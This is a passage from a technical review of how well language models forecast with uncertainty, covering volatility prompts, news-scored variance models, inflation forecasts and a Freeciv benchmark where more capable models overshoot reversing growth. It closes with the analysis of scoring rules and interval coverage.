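The wording of the GPT-4 prompt came from a survey of finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of American companies. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) describe the results in *Managerial Miscalibration*. Between 2001 and 2011 they collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the S&P 500's return over the following year, each with an 80% interval. Only 36% of the intervals contained the actual return.

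The executives' intervals averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the historical range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was 42.2 points. If returns were normally distributed, a correctly centred interval that narrow would contain about 34% of returns, so the narrow widths alone could explain the low coverage.

When market uncertainty was high, the executives lowered their lower bounds, but like the skimping forecaster in the earlier example, they didn't widen their ranges enough. Their coverage was worst in those periods, and it reached only 59% even in the least volatile quarters.

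GPT-4's 77% and the executives' 36% come from quite different tasks, which weakens the case for Chen, Green and colleagues' conclusion that language models are better than people at gauging risk. GPT-4 was given up to ten years of returns and forecast one month ahead for thousands of stocks. The executives answered from memory about a single index one year ahead, in a decade that included the 2008 crash. It would be fairer to give people the same table of returns, or to ask the model about the index without one.

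### Volatility forecasts from matched examples

A language model can also forecast volatility itself, which then sets the width of a range, as it does in GARCH.

In *Regime-Aware Financial Volatility Forecasting via In-Context Learning*, Asaad, Mohajer Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026) had GPT-4o-mini forecast the next day's variance for the S&P 500, the NASDAQ and the euro-dollar exchange rate. They measured each day's variance as that day's squared return. They gave the model data from the past seven days and never retrained it, changing only the worked examples in its prompt.

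The researchers built 500 examples from the earlier 70% of the data. For each one, the model made a forecast, learned the correct answer and the size of its error, and revised its forecast three times. They labelled the example "high" if the next day's variance was in the top fifth of the training data and "low" otherwise. When forecasting new days, they averaged the last three days' variances to judge whether the market was turbulent. If it was, they drew more of the five examples in the prompt from the "high" group.

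The comparison methods included GARCH and a variant, GJR-GARCH, in which falling prices raise volatility more than rising ones. They also included HAR, which combines the average variance over the past day, week and month. The table gives mean absolute errors for the S&P 500. An error of 1 equals the variance on a day when the standard deviation is 1%.

| Method | Calm days | Turbulent days | All days |
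|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.25 | 4.85 | 1.17 |
| GARCH | 0.71 | 3.86 | 1.34 |
| GJR-GARCH | 0.72 | 3.76 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.87 | 5.09 | 1.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini, random examples | 0.65 | 3.12 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini, matched examples | 0.65 | 2.73 | 1.14 |

The model had its largest errors on both kinds of day when it was given no examples. Asaad and colleagues describe its forecasts as smooth and slow to react to sudden rises in volatility. Random examples cut the error on turbulent days from 5.09 to 3.12, and examples matched to current conditions cut it to 2.73. Random examples alone therefore achieved about five-sixths of the improvement.

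With matched examples, the error on turbulent days was 27% lower than GJR-GARCH's. The paper's introduction reports the 27% as the reduction in overall error, but the overall error was only 3% lower than that of HAR, the best classical method. On turbulent days, the improvement over the best classical method was 5% for the NASDAQ and 40% for the exchange rate.

Asaad and colleagues sorted the test days by their actual variance, which favors high forecasts on turbulent days, as it favored the extremist forecaster. This can't fully explain the matched method's advantage, because that method also beat GARCH on calm days, but it makes the size of the advantage uncertain. Sorting by the variance of the previous three days, which the researchers had already calculated, would have avoided the problem. The S&P 500 figures are also slightly inconsistent. The overall errors imply that about 20% of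 days were turbulent for the classical methods and 23% for the three GPT-4o-mini rows with examples, two of which appear above, so the methods may not have been tested on exactly the same days.

The choice of error measure also matters when setting a range. Mean absolute error rewards a forecast of the median squared return, which is well below the average. If returns are normal, the median is only 45% of the true variance, so a 90% range built from forecasts with the best possible mean absolute error would contain just 73% of outcomes. Root mean squared error is more informative here because it rewards a forecast of the average. By that measure, matched examples beat the best classical method by 3% on the S&P 500, 8% on the NASDAQ and 4% on the exchange rate.

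Asaad and colleagues tested only point forecasts of variance, so their results don't establish the coverage of ranges built from those forecasts. The results do suggest that a model's sensitivity to turbulence depends heavily on its prompt.

### News scores that could not change the forecast

A language model that reads news of a bank failure might be able to widen its forecast range before the turbulence shows up in prices, which a forecast based only on past returns can't do. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (Mohanty, 2026) tested this idea, but the test failed.

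Mohanty tested whether an AI model's ratings of news headlines improved forecasts of the next day's risk for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and QQQ, which tracks the Nasdaq-100. An OpenAI model labelled gpt-5.6-luna read up to 25 headlines for each trading day and rated their overall importance for US stocks from 0 to 100. For each fund, Mohanty forecast the variance and the probability of an unusually large move. Variance forecasts like these can help calculate a prediction interval or Value-at-Risk, a loss limit that banks use.

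The baseline was demanding. It used the VIX and its Nasdaq counterpart, which measure the volatility that investors expect, as implied by option prices. Option traders read the news too, so the scores had to add something that the traders had missed. For variance, the combined forecast was

variance = option-implied variance × exp(c + d × (score − 50)/25)

Here c is a constant and d is the weight on the news. If d is zero, the score has no effect. If d were 0.1, a rise in the score from 50 to 100 would increase the variance by 22% and widen a range by about 10%.

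Mohanty estimated the weights from 250 days in 2022 and required them to be zero or positive, because he assumed that important news shouldn't reduce risk. All four weights came out as zero. By then he had already paid for the model to score the headlines from 2023 to 2026. None of the 856 usable scores could change a forecast, so the forecasts tied exactly with the baseline every day, and adding more days would not have changed that.

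He then fixed the forecasting model by allowing negative weights, and all four became negative. The weight for SPY's variance was −0.159, so raising the score from 50 to 100 would cut the forecast variance by 27% and narrow a range by about 15%. The weight only measures how the score should adjust the option-implied forecast, so it can be negative even if important news makes prices swing more. Investors may already have reacted to the news by the market's close, or the news may have settled an open question. The model that scored the news also rated its importance over the next one to five days, while the forecast covered only one.

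With the repair, none of the four forecasts improved in the later period, and both variance forecasts got worse, although not significantly once Mohanty corrected for making four comparisons. The scores did contain some information. Their rank correlation with the size of the next day's move was about 0.14 for SPY and 0.13 for QQQ, but both fell to about 0.05 after he accounted for option prices. So for these two funds, most of the information in the model's scores about the next day's volatility was already in a publicly quoted index.

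Mohanty also replaced the scores with a simple count of relevant headlines, which takes almost no computation. The count produced a significant but small improvement in SPY's variance forecast, which the model's scores failed to match. The improvement was roughly equal to the gain from correcting a variance that was 8% off, which changes the width of a range by about 4%. The count isn't a better signal in general, because it made SPY's large-move forecast and QQQ's variance forecast worse.

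The experiment covers one model, one way of scoring headlines and one year of calibration data. The model also had access to the dates, so it may have recalled some of the events. That would normally inflate its scores, so memory is unlikely to explain the failure.

### Checking that news can move the forecast at all

Mohanty proposes a check that would have caught the problem before he paid for the later scores. It needs only the calibration data. A researcher fits the model, picks a few days with low, medium and high baseline risk, and holds everything about those days fixed except the news score. She then runs the score through its observed range and records the largest change in the forecast:

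D = largest value of |forecast with score s − forecast with score s′|

If D is zero, the news can't affect the forecast and the experiment should stop. It should also stop if D is smaller than the smallest change worth paying to study, a threshold chosen in advance.

The threshold matters because a weight can be nonzero and still barely change a forecast. After the repair, the weight for SPY's probability of a large move was −0.005, which would have passed a check for nonzero weights. But moving the score across its whole range would change a 10% probability by only about 0.2 percentage points.

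A forecast that passes the check can respond to news, but it may not respond correctly. The repaired variance forecasts, for example, responded to the scores but didn't improve.

Researchers could apply the same check to ranges that a language model writes directly by keeping the question fixed, replacing a quiet news item with an alarming one, and comparing the widths over many repeated answers. If the widths never differed by more than the usual variation between answers, there would be little point in collecting months of forecasts to test whether the model widens its ranges at the right times.

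### Inflation forecasts that barely moved

A model can also fail to respond because it has no access to the news. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US consumer price inflation for the current month and the next 12. The model had no internet connection, and its training data ended in 2023.

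For the current month, its mean squared error was about seven times that of the Cleveland Fed's statistical model. It got the direction of change wrong in 54% of months, compared with 15% for the Cleveland Fed. Its forecasts for the year ahead started at about the same level and followed about the same path each month, whatever inflation had done in the meantime. When the researchers added the top ten Bing search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate.

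The researchers prompted for a single number for each month, so the study provides no direct evidence about ranges. Still, a model with no information about an inflation shock can't widen its range in response. At best, it can give a range wide enough to allow for everything that might have happened since its training ended.

Testing ranges on past events can be misleading if the model's training data included the outcomes. Alam and colleagues also told the same model to pretend that it was May 2021 and to forecast inflation for May 2022. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, yet 17.5% of the model's forecasts were 8.6%, almost exactly the actual rate of 8.5%. The model probably used the actual rate from its training data, despite the instruction not to.

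The spread of those forecasts stretched upwards just before the largest rise in inflation in decades, which could be mistaken for a sign that the model had anticipated the uncertainty. Memory of what happened can therefore make a model's ranges appear to respond to uncertainty, and the risk is greatest for famous shocks because training data covers them heavily. This risk also casts doubt on earlier successes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024) found that Google's PaLM generally forecast inflation more accurately than a survey of professional forecasters, but they tested it on 2019 to 2023, years whose outcomes it may have seen in training.

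### Live forecasts with access to the news

Newer models that can search the web do react. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour before their official release. The releases ran from December 2025 to May 2026, so none of the answers existed when the models made their estimates.

The researchers scored each model by how well its differences from professional economists' consensus predicted the stock market's reaction to the release. GPT-5 tied with the consensus. The other three did somewhat worse, and the models generally struggled with inflation.

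GPT-5's estimate of March 2026 inflation stayed around 2.7% until early April, then jumped to about 3% within a few hours on April 8 and stayed close to the figure released two days later. Also on April 8, a government report showed an unexpectedly large fall in gasoline stocks, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. GPT-5 had clearly taken in new information. Zhao and colleagues link the jump to these two events, but they identified the events afterwards, so the link is plausible but not proven.

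A model can react quickly to news but by the wrong amount. In a follow-up in July and August 2026, the researchers measured how far Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates departed from the consensus, scaled by each indicator's past surprises. The estimates departed by 0.97 on average, compared with 0.62 for the official figures, and in the right direction only 38% of the time. A team of agents built on the same model, with one agent checking another's work, departed by 0.26 on average and got the direction right 54% of the time.

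All of these were point estimates, and the study's simulated bets also ignored uncertainty. Prediction markets divide an indicator's possible values into bands, and the researchers placed each one-dollar bet on the band that contained the model's estimate. The results show that access to current news can correct outdated estimates, but they don't show whether a model becomes less certain when the news is confusing.

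### Does a range change after a news event?

No published study appears to compare the widths of numerical ranges a language model gives just before and just after a news event. Several come close, but each lacks one part of this test.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares models' forecasts before and after they see news, but the forecasts are single probabilities rather than ranges. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos gave small open models 1,613 pairs of yes-or-no questions and news items, and compared the change in each model's probability with the change in the crowd's forecast on Metaculus. The models often moved in the right direction but by too little. The largest had only 8 billion parameters, so today's leading models may do better.

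For *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash read transcripts of 293 European Central Bank press conferences and play 30 traders with different attitudes to risk, each forecasting interest rates. He compared the spread between the traders' forecasts with how much market rates moved the next day. The rank correlation was about 0.5, and it held up on conferences from January 2025 onwards, which he treats as unseen by the model. The spread also added information beyond recent volatility.

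This is the best evidence here that a model's forecasts can spread out in response to the text of a news event. But a rank correlation shows only that disagreement tended to be higher when volatility was higher. If disagreement rose by just 10% each time volatility doubled, the rank correlation would be perfect, yet a range based on disagreement would still be far too narrow in turbulent periods. Giving the model the market's volatility around the three previous conferences reduced the errors in scale, much as worked examples helped GPT-4o-mini.

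Other studies measured actual intervals but did not test a language model's response to news. The 2025 paper *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* adds signals from online text to a statistical model of inflation. It reports that its best version cut the average interval length from 4.16 to 3.25 while covering 96% of outcomes. Those are averages over the whole test, so they can't show whether the intervals widened when inflation became harder to predict.

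*Opening the Black Box* (2025) reports interval widths by period for machine-learning estimates of Singapore's economic growth. Intervals from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, were 4.3 times as wide during the COVID-19 period as before it. Intervals from a random forest, which averages many decision trees, widened mostly afterwards. They were 1.9 times their original width during the pandemic and 4.7 times after it. Without knowing how often each method's intervals contained the actual growth rate in each period, we can't tell which method was closer to right.

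A proper test would also have to allow for news that reduces uncertainty. A model's range for interest rates should narrow once a scheduled central bank decision is announced, but it should usually widen after an unexpected event such as a resignation. Counting every widening as a success would reward a model that widens its range after any news.

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) describes a regression for testing whether a prediction market's distribution for the next economic release is wider after a large surprise in the previous one. The regression controls for how much professional forecasters currently disagree, since some releases are hard to predict whatever happened last time. People rather than AI systems set the odds in these markets, but the same regression would work on ranges from a language model. Zhao and colleagues already collect estimates every hour up to each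 release, so they would mainly need to ask for a lower and an upper bound as well.

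## Forecasting growth that suddenly reverses

Three of the monthly indicators that Zhao and colleagues followed changed direction sharply during their live test. Each time, all four models' forecasts stayed close to the recent trend and erred in the same direction. For industrial production, all four got the sign of the change wrong. Three reversals are a small sample, and the models gave no ranges, but reversals call for a different kind of range than ordinary volatility does. A wider range around the same centre is roughly what a forecaster needs when a stock turns volatile, but the range for a fast-growing series that may collapse has to extend far below the trend, and widening it upwards doesn't help.

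*Is Capability a Liability?*, by Merrill, Lee and Karger, tested 29 language models on forecasting series whose growth suddenly reverses. The more capable models gave wider ranges, but mainly by raising the upper end. At long horizons, their forecasts scored worse than those of less capable models.

### A strategy game with a hidden future

The study's main benchmark, ForecastBench-Sim, uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, collect taxes, research technologies and fight wars. Computer players play out a game, and the researchers freeze it at turn 60. A language model then reads a report of about 300 lines that gives each civilization's treasury, population, territory and other figures every five turns, and lists events such as changes of government. In one game, the treasury of a civilization called Komi rises from 50 to 261 gold over the 60 turns, with larger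 increases towards the end.

The model forecasts six quantities: treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score. It forecasts each at seven horizons, every 30 turns from turn 90 to turn 270. Each forecast has five quantiles: p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90. The span from the 10% quantile (p10) to the 90% quantile (p90) is an 80% range. Every game is newly generated, so no model can have seen the outcome in training.

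Misreading the reports doesn't explain the errors. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) asked nine of the models for figures already in the report, and all nine answered almost perfectly.

Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard benchmarks into one number. The models' scores ranged from 114 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 155 for Claude Opus 4.6. They ranked the models by this index and by mean CRPS, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of +1 means that the more capable of any two models always forecast better, −1 means it always forecast worse, and 0 means there was no tendency either way.

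### From +0.67 to −0.42

At turn 90, more capable models tended to do better, with a correlation of +0.67 across 28 models. The correlation fell as the horizon lengthened, reaching −0.42 by turn 270. The negative correlation is the opposite of the pattern on QuantSightBench, where newer models generally had better coverage.

The 95% confidence interval for the −0.42 figure runs from −0.72 to −0.02, barely excluding zero. It accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of models. Lee and colleagues list 11 simulated worlds in the benchmark, so the 330 questions at each horizon come from few independent histories. Another set of games could change the figure more than the interval suggests.

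The result doesn't depend on any one company's models, though. When Merrill and colleagues left out each of the seven providers in turn, the correlation stayed between −0.35 and −0.53. Keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families strengthened it to −0.68.

It depends much more on what the models were forecasting:

| Quantity at turn 270 | Correlation of capability with forecast quality |
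|---|---|
| Treasury | −0.46 |
| Territory | −0.36 |
| Population | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | −0.10 |
| Overall score | +0.12 |
| Number of technologies | +0.22 |

The four negative figures are for quantities that often fall during a game. The other two are technologies, which a civilization can't lose, and the overall score, which rarely declines for long. The paper's main text gives the chance of such a clean split as 1 in 64, but an appendix withdraws that number because all six forecasts concern the same games and have related errors.

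Only the treasury figure is statistically significant by itself. Treasuries are by far the least stable quantity, dropping more than 40% from their peak in 91% of worlds, while the other three decline in 35% to 48%. Without treasuries, the correlation for the quantities that can fall weakens from about −0.5 to −0.26, which chance could explain. The game therefore provides good evidence about collapsing treasuries but only weak evidence about the other three quantities.

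### Ranges that widen upwards

CRPS averages the pinball losses of the quantiles, so the researchers could check which quantile was responsible. For the four quantities that can fall, the correlation between capability and the quality of p90 fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while the correlation for p10 hardly changed.

More capable models also gave wider ranges, with a correlation of +0.73 between capability and the distance from p10 to p90. The lower half of the range, from p10 to p50, widened almost as consistently as the upper half. The share of outcomes below p10 had no relation to capability (+0.01), which suggests that the ranges widened because the median and p90 rose while p10 stayed the same, not because more capable models allowed for deeper falls.

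An invented example shows how this affects the score. A civilization has 300 gold, and its treasury has been growing faster and faster. Three forecasters all set p10 at 250 gold but choose different values for p90. Either a war cuts the treasury to 100 gold, or it keeps growing and reaches 2,500.

| Forecast | p90 | p90 loss if the treasury falls to 100 | p90 loss if it grows to 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
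| Cautious | 800 | 70 | 1,530 |
| Growth | 3,000 | 290 | 50 |
| Runaway | 30,000 | 2,990 | 2,750 |

After a collapse to 100 gold, each unit by which p90 is too high adds 0.1 to the loss, so the cautious forecaster loses 0.1 × 700 = 70 on p90 and the growth forecaster loses 0.1 × 2,900 = 290. All three forecasters also lose 0.9 × 150 = 135 on p10, which is 150 above the outcome. The widest range is more than 50 times as wide as the narrowest, but neither contains the outcome. Lowering p10 to 50 would have put the outcome inside each of the three ranges and cut the loss on p10 from 135 to 5.

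The models' p10 for treasuries was much too high. Lee and colleagues report that about half of treasury outcomes fell below it at the last two horizons, when only a tenth should have.

The growth forecast can be reasonable even though it does worse than the cautious one after a collapse. Its loss is 220 higher if there is a collapse and 1,480 lower if growth continues, so its expected loss is lower unless the probability of a collapse exceeds 87%. The runaway forecast does worse than the cautious one in both cases. How to interpret the study therefore depends on whether capable models behave more like the growth forecaster or the runaway one.

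### Simulated epidemics and straight lines

Freeciv is too complex to show what causes the effect, so Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with the SIR model, a standard set of equations for how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. New infections grow exponentially at first. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%, and cases peak and decline. The language models saw the first 60 days as numbers, with no mention of disease, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62.

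For comparison, the researchers made series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. The correlation on these was +0.61, and it was +0.70 when the drop was permanent, so a crash alone doesn't put capable models at a disadvantage. A forecaster who ignores the possibility of a crash can only be wrong by a limited amount on a straight line, while the error from extending an exponential curve keeps multiplying.

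The researchers conclude that the effect needs both accelerating growth and a reversal. The need for accelerating growth is well supported, but they partly assume the need for a reversal, because they didn't test accelerating growth that continues. There is also reason to doubt that assumption, since the correlation was negative at every horizon, including 30 days ahead, when only about a quarter of the simulated epidemics had reached their public-health measure. Some of the others may have been slowing anyway as susceptible people ran out, so a slowdown alone might be enough to make an exponential forecast fail badly.

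Capable models are usually both large and post-trained, so a further experiment separated the effects of size and post-training. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Meta released Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each as a "base" model without post-training and an "instruct" model with it. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers had all four models continue each series of numbers ten times, and scored the spread of the continuations. The table gives CRPS for forecasts 210 days ahead on 100 simulated epidemics. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest scores.

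| Llama 3.1 model | Median CRPS | Trimmed mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70 billion, instruct | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405 billion, instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and together they made them worse than either effect would suggest. On straight-line series without a crash, all four models had trimmed means between about 6 and 7. On the epidemics, the four models also scored within a factor of two of each other sixteen days ahead, so the effect of size and post-training appears only at longer horizons.

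"Post-training" here covers everything Meta did after the base stage, including safety training and formatting, so the experiment can't show which part caused the problem. Continuing a list of numbers is also a different task from stating five quantiles.

### Real epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

The pattern held on most of the real data, again with unlabelled numbers:

| Series | Number of series | Horizon | Correlation |
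|---|---|---|---|
| Daily COVID-19 cases by country | 60 | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in US metropolitan areas | 19 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Weekly measles cases by US state and season | 1,339 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| The same measles series | 1,339 | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| Weekly influenza, modern US regions | 50 | Pooled | +0.14 |

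The first three rows are weak evidence about how often models fail this way, because the researchers picked cases where they already knew growth had reversed. The house-price histories, for instance, stop in December 2005, shortly before the crash. A forecaster who always predicts collapse would score well on such a set, as the extremist forecaster did when Lerch and colleagues counted only the highest outcomes.

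The measles test was designed to answer this objection. It includes every state's season from 1928 to 1962 that had enough data and a peak of at least 50 weekly cases, rather than seasons chosen for their severity. The data end with the last full season before a vaccine. Each model saw 12 weeks of case counts, starting from the late-summer low, and forecast the following weeks. More capable models did better than less capable ones at two weeks, about the same at around eight weeks, and worse from 12 weeks onwards.

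This addresses the objection that only spectacular collapses were picked. It still doesn't provide a fair mix of series that reverse and series that don't, because every measles season eventually declines. The result also depends heavily on the three Mistral models, which were among the best forecasters despite being near the bottom of the capability index. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

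Disease data don't automatically give a negative correlation. For influenza, the correlation was +0.14 in the modern series and +0.22 in a set of explosive historical outbreaks. Neither was distinguishable from zero, and only seven models completed the historical set. Merrill and colleagues say that they settled on accelerating growth as the trigger before testing either disease, and that influenza doesn't grow explosively enough. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they are so imprecise that they are consistent with others too.

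### Naming the domain and warning about the trend

To test whether a warning would help the models, the researchers added a sentence saying that the current trend may or may not continue. This made no real difference to the correlation for COVID-19 (−0.60) or hyperinflation (−0.50), but for house prices the correlation weakened from −0.67 to −0.26.

Describing the data in the prompt changed the correlation more for some datasets than for others. When the prompt included the country and start date, the COVID-19 correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. The negative correlation disappeared for house prices, weakened for measles and the simulated epidemics, and didn't change for hyperinflation.

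The COVID-19 improvement is hard to attribute to better judgement about uncertainty, because a model given the country and date may have memorised how the pandemic went there, much as GPT-4 Turbo seemed to have memorised inflation in 2022. A more careful test used measles data and described the series only as "the trajectory of a communicable disease", without naming the disease, place or year. For the 23 models with enough usable answers, the correlation moved from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks. General knowledge that epidemics end seems to help, especially when the forecast reaches far enough ahead for the epidemic to have ended.

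Hyperinflation is the puzzling case, because four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly what was happening in a given country and period. While forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them, "adding downside uncertainty". It then followed the trend, without turning that risk into a lower quantile, and gave a median about seven million times too high. Telling a model to set p10 by imagining that the reform succeeds might work better than a general warning, but the study didn't test this.

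### Why yes-or-no questions give the opposite answer

Most forecasting benchmarks for language models use questions about whether something will happen. They usually grade the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). ForecastBench-Sim also has questions of this kind, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. More capable models did better on these questions, with a correlation of +0.45.

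The question format doesn't explain the difference. Merrill and colleagues took the five quantiles the models had already given, worked out the implied probability of exceeding a middling value, and scored that probability. For the quantities that can fall, the correlation was +0.50, compared with −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored with CRPS.

The treasury example shows how both can be true. Suppose the growth and runaway forecasters both put p75 at 1,000 gold and keep their p90s of 3,000 and 30,000. The growth forecaster then gives a probability of about 14% that the treasury will exceed 2,500 gold, and the runaway forecaster gives about 24%. If the treasury falls to 100, their Brier scores on that question are 0.02 and 0.06, both close to the perfect score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

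CRPS adds up the same kind of squared error over every possible threshold. Between p75 and p90, the error at each threshold is at most 0.0625 for both forecasters. But that range spans 2,000 gold for the growth forecaster and 29,000 for the runaway forecaster, so it adds about 65 to the first one's CRPS and about 940 to the second's. A yes-or-no question tests only one threshold, where the penalty is never more than 1, so it can't penalize a forecast for setting its upper bound far too high.

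Changing the threshold didn't reverse the result on measles either. At 16 weeks, more capable models were better at judging whether case counts would exceed a threshold, as measured by Brier score, at all nine thresholds tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual counts. The rank correlations ran from +0.28 to +0.55. This suggests that these models' poor CRPS comes largely from levels that case counts rarely or never reached, although rank correlations can't be added across thresholds as scores can.

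Which score matters depends on the use. A hospital that needs to know whether cases will exceed its 200 beds should compare models by their Brier scores for that threshold, and so choose the more capable one. An agency that orders vaccine doses equal to p90 pays for every excess dose, so the distance between p90 and the outcome matters. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting a whole-distribution score beside the yes-or-no score, which is sensible because neither can replace the other.

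### How much comes from a few explosive forecasts

The rank correlation here limits the influence of models with extreme scores, but not the influence of extreme forecasts on a model's rank. Each model is ranked by its mean CRPS over all series, and a few extreme forecasts can largely determine that mean.

On measles at 16 weeks, the Mistral models had a mean CRPS of about 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast each had one over 100,000. If 1% of the series were responsible for a mean of 100,000, the score on each of those would be around 10 million cases, even though each series counts weekly cases in a single state. Such forecasts come from extending an exponential curve without checking whether the result is possible. In the Llama experiment, the ordinary mean for the largest instruct model was 3.9 × 10⁵⁴, although the largest simulated population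 was one million.

The explosions also occurred in a less capable model, DeepSeek-V3, which is in the lower half of the index. Three capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 at the top of the index, scored between about 520 and 630 at 16 weeks on a smaller set of measles series with the disease named. Those scores aren't directly comparable with the Mistral figure of 400, but they suggest a gap far smaller than in the explosions. A rank correlation doesn't reflect that difference, because it treats a model that is 30% worse the same as one that is 250 times worse.

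Post-training raised the median CRPS of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model by only a fifth, even though 41% of series got at least ten times worse. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the median rose 34-fold. Extreme series therefore explain most of the worsening in the smaller model but not in the larger one. The correlations across the 28 models use mean scores, and recalculating them with medians would show whether extreme series also explain the effect in the newer systems.

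Scoring the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes would be another check. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, show that ordinary CRPS treats errors in a growth rate unequally. If one forecast overestimates the growth rate by ε and another underestimates it by the same amount, then after time t

error of the high forecast / error of the low forecast = exp(ε × t)

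If the growth rate is wrong by 0.1 a week, the high forecast's error is 1.2 times as large as the low forecast's after two weeks and five times as large after 16. Models that overestimate growth will therefore look increasingly worse at longer horizons than models that underestimate it by the same amount. This may explain some of the drop in the correlation between short and long horizons.

The two errors are equal on a log scale. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on this scale, the model rankings changed, and missing a downturn after a peak was penalized less. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) similarly uses log incidence to limit the influence of extreme forecasts made during exponential growth. Merrill and colleagues object that the absolute size of an overshoot is the failure they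 want to measure. That is a fair reason for someone who pays by the dose or the bed to use ordinary CRPS, but it doesn't show that capable models understand growth less well.

A later Freeciv benchmark, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), suggests how much the scoring matters. It also asked for five quantiles, at horizons of 60 to 300 turns, and found that more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of +0.84 in the main setting and at least +0.67 in two others. It scored treasury and population on a log scale and compared each model's loss with that of a simple trend. It also capped the penalty, so a model whose loss was twice the trend's got the same −1 as one whose loss was a million times larger.

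Under those rules, runaway forecasts can't dominate. But Li and colleagues also tested newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different capability index, and let all 11 models reason before answering. Any of these changes could have produced the positive result, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

### Whether more reasoning would help

On the simulated and historical series, Merrill and colleagues set reasoning effort to the minimum wherever a model allowed it. This seems unfair to capable models, which might catch an impossible number with more reasoning. In the game, however, models ran with their default settings, and the negative correlation was somewhat stronger among the 11 that reasoned (−0.56), though not statistically significant with so few models.

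The researchers also reran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning on 300 measles series. At 16 weeks, CRPS changed by less than 5% for all three, and the overall correlation barely moved. But none of these three had produced the explosive averages, and the prompts named the disease, so there was less to correct. The Grok model with a measles score above 100,000 is better evidence, because it had reasoning switched on. Reasoning therefore doesn't rule out such forecasts, but whether it makes them rarer is still unknown.

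### When a higher p90 is right

On average, the models' p90 was too low, although the paper describes capable models as overcommitted to growth, which suggests that their p90 was too high. 90% of outcomes should be below the p90. In the game at turn 270, the share was only 61% for the quantities that can fall, and on measles at 16 weeks it was 21%. More capable models came closer to 90% in both cases, with correlations of +0.53 and +0.54.

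If the average model had raised every p90 on measles by one case, its pinball loss would have fallen by 0.9 on 79% of series and risen by 0.1 on the other 21%, a net improvement of about 0.69. The same calculation for the game gives an improvement of about 0.29 per unit. A moderately higher p90 would have been better in both, so capable models were right to raise theirs.

These figures also conflict with the paper's account of where the losses arise. Merrill and colleagues say that a high p90 reduces the loss in the rare cases that reach it and increases it by more in the common cases that stay low. On measles at 16 weeks, outcomes above p90 were the common case for the average model. The forecast date helps explain this. The forecasts were made 12 weeks after a late-summer low, so the 16-week outcomes fall in about March, when many outbreaks were evidently still far larger than the models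 expected. The large losses must then come from a minority of series in which p90 was enormously too high, which is the runaway forecaster's error. So on measles, the reversal of growth may matter less than the title "regime change" implies.

Human-built epidemic models gave upper bounds that were too low when COVID-19 cases surged. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. Coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. The combined national forecast also missed the steep decline of January 2021. After repeated periods of low coverage, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. Language models are therefore not alone in missing turns in both directions, and an agency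 that chose models for their low p90 would have been worse off each time a wave began to grow.

The lower bound is harder to defend. If half of treasury outcomes and at least a tenth of the others fell below p10 in the game, then a fifth of all outcomes for quantities that can fall were below p10. Another 39% were above p90, so the 80% ranges would have contained only about 40% of outcomes. More capable models had fewer outcomes above p90, sometimes because they set upper bounds far beyond anything possible, but no fewer below p10.

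## Conformal methods on stock volatility and COVID-19 counts

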